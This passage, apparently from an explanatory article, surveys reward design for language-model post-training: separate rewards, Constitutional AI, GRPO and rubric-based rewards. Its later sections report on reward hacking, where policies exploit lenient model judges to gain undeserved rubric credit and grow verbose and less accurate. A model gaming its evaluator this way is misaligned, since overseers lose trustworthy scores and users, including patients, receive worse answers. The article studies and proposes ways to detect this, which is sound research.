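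The three rewards conflicted. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the policy copied so much from the passages that its answers became 76 per cent longer. Without the reward for factual accuracy, it gave short, direct answers and invented many facts. Doubling the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter but less accurate and less complete. Designers who use separate rewards have to decide how much each kind of fault counts, a judgement that people make themselves when they compare whole answers.

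### Principles applied by a model

Both approaches still needed people to read every labelled output. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had a language model do much of this reading, guided by a short list of written principles about avoiding harm. The model first answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train the reward model to judge harm.

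People wrote the principles and still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Google researchers went further in *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, 2023) by giving a language model written instructions for choosing between summaries and training a policy on its choices. Human evaluators liked the policy's summaries about as much as those from a policy trained on human comparisons. People still wrote the instructions and judged the results, and the model learned what makes a good summary from text that people wrote.

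The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats Constitutional AI as an early step from overall judgements to explicit criteria. But general principles leave out details that have to come from criteria written for the particular question. For example, a rule against harmful advice does not specify that an answer about a child's fever should explain when to call a doctor.

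### Verifiable rewards and the tasks they left out

In 2025, the success of verifiable rewards gave researchers a new reason to write such criteria. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model on mathematics and code with rewards from rule-based checks, and the model began to correct itself and reason at length. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this success partly to the absence of a learned reward model. The policy was trained against the right answer, so it had no prediction errors to exploit.

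The usual algorithm for such training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and each response's advantage is its reward's distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Because the group average serves as the baseline, GRPO does not need the separate network that PPO uses to predict rewards. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the policy.

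These checks do not cover medical advice, creative writing or open-ended research, which have no answer key. But GRPO works with any source of rewards, so researchers could keep the algorithm and replace the checker with a model judge and a rubric.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric for training is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. Positive weights go to things a response should do and negative weights to faults. A model judge decides whether each criterion holds, giving g = 1 if it does and g = 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

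$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever. The rubric assigns 5 points to explaining when to call a doctor, 3 to asking the child's age and −4 to recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. Avoiding the aspirin recommendation earns 4 points, so a response that explains when to call a doctor but doesn't ask the child's age or mention aspirin scores (5 + 0 + 4)/12, or 0.75. If the judge wrongly decides that the response asked the age, the score rises to 12/12, or 1.0, and the policy can't gain anything by actually asking.

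*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software package for scoring with rubrics, subtracts the penalties and divides by the positive weights alone. The same response then scores 5/8, or 0.63. An empty response scores zero, whereas the first formula gives it 4/12 for avoiding aspirin. The difference matters when people read the scores but hardly at all in GRPO. For any one prompt, both scores increase linearly with the total points earned, so the advantages are the same after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. They differ only when some responses in a group earn a negative total, because *Autorubric* raises those scores to zero.

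A weighted sum can also let two good features make up for most of a dangerous one. A response that explains when to call a doctor and asks the age, but recommends aspirin, scores 8/12, or 0.67, by the first formula. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* by setting the reward to zero whenever a response fails an essential criterion.

For questions about images, Yu and colleagues also let a program check every criterion that has a definite answer. One model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a position, and the program compares it with the correct value. The extracting model is not shown the correct value, so that it cannot copy it by mistake. A model judge assesses the remaining criteria. Across three training collections, this method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on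 verifiable rewards alone. Many of the benchmark questions have a definite answer, so the gain shows that extra criteria can improve accuracy but is little evidence that they help with matters of taste.

*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues (2025), was an influential early use of rubrics in reinforcement learning. As Jia and colleagues describe it, the method prompts a language model to write the criteria. It then either adds up a judge model's separate verdicts on each criterion or has the judge consider all the criteria together and give one score. In both versions, the rubric is fixed before training and the judge sees one response at a time.

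### Comparing two answers under a rubric

Jia and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, object that scoring responses one at a time requires the judge to keep to the same standard across prompts and occasions. Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty with human ratings in 2019 and switched to choices. *Open Rubric System* makes a similar switch with a model judge. The judge first lists how two responses differ, then writes weighted criteria suited to those differences. For each criterion it gives a verdict v from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program computes the weighted average:

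$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the criteria are accuracy, tone and brevity, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the first of two responses is slightly more accurate, slightly worse in tone and much briefer, the score is (3 − 2 + 2)/6, or 0.5. Programs check requirements such as word counts separately, and their results are added to the reward.

The judge follows general written guidelines for choosing criteria and weights. An automated search refined these guidelines by testing each version on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. The refined guidelines raised the judge's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark from 85.4 to 90.7 per cent. Human preferences therefore still shaped the judge, through a few pages of text that people can read and edit.

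The system agreed with the benchmark labels 89.4 per cent of the time on average over four collections, compared with 84.3 per cent for the best conventional reward model tested. Scoring one response at a time under the same guidelines lowered agreement to 86.1 per cent. Writing the criteria before seeing the two responses also lowered accuracy.

Comparing every pair in a group would take too much computation for training, since a group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), an earlier study of creative writing, Ruipeng Jia and other colleagues instead picked one response from the group at random and compared the other 15 with it. The result then depends on which response is picked. If it is the worst and the judge only names winners, the other 15 all win and their order is lost. The graded verdicts of *Open Rubric System* preserve some of that order.

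In their reinforcement learning test, Jia and colleagues trained the same policy on the same prompts with three different rewards. The average score on five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with rubric scores for single responses and 71.3 with rubric comparisons. Nearly three-quarters of the gain from 68.4 to 71.3 came from JudgeMark, which tests how well a model judges creative writing. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by a point. None of the five benchmarks uses human ratings of the policy's own writing. The judge ran on 128 graphics processors, and scoring took 45 per cent of the training time.

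### Training the rubric writer

A model can also learn to write rubrics. In Rubric-ARM, the method described in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a rubric after seeing only the prompt, and a second model, the judge, uses it to choose between two responses. The model being trained receives a reward of 1 when the judge chooses the response marked as preferred in the training data.

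Training both models at once would be unstable, because each would be adapting to changes in the other. Xu and colleagues therefore alternate, freezing the rubric writer while they train the judge, then freezing the judge while they train the writer. They train the judge first because a poor judge gives the writer misleading rewards. A good rubric gets no reward if the judge misapplies it. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on ten tests of judging from 74.8 to 72.4 per cent. On the test of precise instructions, accuracy fell from 41.9 to 24.4 per cent.

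The researchers then used the judge's choices to train a seven-billion-parameter model with DPO and compared its scores with published results for other judges. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The other two benchmarks use a model judge to compare answers, and their scores in the table include corrections for style or length.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
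|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Model judge without a rubric | 75.2 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Conventional reward model (Skywork) | 76.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklists written for each prompt | 78.6 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 59.5 | 42.5 |

Checklists did better than a model judge's overall verdict on all three benchmarks, which supports breaking a judgement into parts, but they did not always beat a conventional reward model. Rubric-ARM scored highest, though it beat the conventional reward model by only a point on AlpacaEval.

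Creative writing was harder to judge. On WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of paired texts in genres that include poetry and advertising, Rubric-ARM picked the preferred text 63.2 per cent of the time. This was the best result among the judges compared, but guessing would get 50 per cent. None of the judges had been trained on this kind of writing. On a separate benchmark in which a model judge scores stories, the policy trained with Rubric-ARM scored 39.3 and one trained with the method of Gunjal and colleagues scored 38.8. The second figure comes from another paper, so the half-point difference is little evidence that Rubric-ARM is better.

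### Lenient judges

A reward model's errors are hard to see because it outputs a single number. With a rubric, researchers can see which criterion the judge got wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics in this way to study how a policy exploits a model judge. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. One judge supplied the rewards during training. Afterwards, a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

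Before training, the researchers measured how often candidate judges agreed with the panel's majority. In the table, "wrongly credited" is the share of all criteria that the judge accepted and the panel rejected.

| Judge | Agreement, medical | Wrongly credited, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
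| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

All three gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. *Autorubric* reports a similar leniency in another model judge. Such errors may do little harm when a judge ranks finished systems, but training rewards a policy for producing outputs that trigger them.

The researchers trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit that all three panel members rejected. If a policy gained credit for two criteria weighted 5 and 3, and all three members rejected only the second, the rate would be 3/8, or 37.5 per cent.

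With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. The judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. Because a judge's random errors also produce new credits that a panel would reject, the rise under the weak judge is stronger evidence than the level. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise.

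HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, served as an outside check on both policies. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Earlier researchers had seen the same rise and fall with reward models. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Both judges sometimes accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the response never made, or gave credit just for being on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, in almost the same proportions. Writing clearer criteria might prevent some of them, for instance by splitting a two-part requirement into two criteria.

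Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a less expensive way to tell when to stop training. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses, and measured how much less probable the same responses were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway, at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's own scores did not show that it was time to stop. Across the four main runs, this measure's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97.

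### Faults that the rubric left out

Even after training with the strong judge, the medical policy beat the untrained model only when the panel's models were given the rubric. They preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8 per cent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

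The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 per cent rewarded correctness or avoiding faults. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of correctness and fault criteria it met fell slightly. Its responses grew longer and contained more false claims. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar problem in 2023, when removing the relevance reward made the policy copy whole passages.

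This makes the HealthBench result look less reassuring, because its rubrics also put 76 per cent of their weight on what a response should contain. A policy could therefore raise its score while becoming long-winded and less accurate.

Stronger judging still cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical prompts and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. But models judged the quality, and no people compared the trained and untrained responses. Model judges often favour longer answers, but here they preferred the shorter ones, so that bias cannot explain the result. The link between the rubrics' weights and the decline is a correlation, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing by changing the weights or adding criteria for specific faults.

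Extra criteria help only if the judge can apply them. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87 per cent of the time, but it recognised only 14 per cent of the responses labelled too long. A program could check length instead by counting words, but there is no comparable check for relevance or subtle falsehoods.
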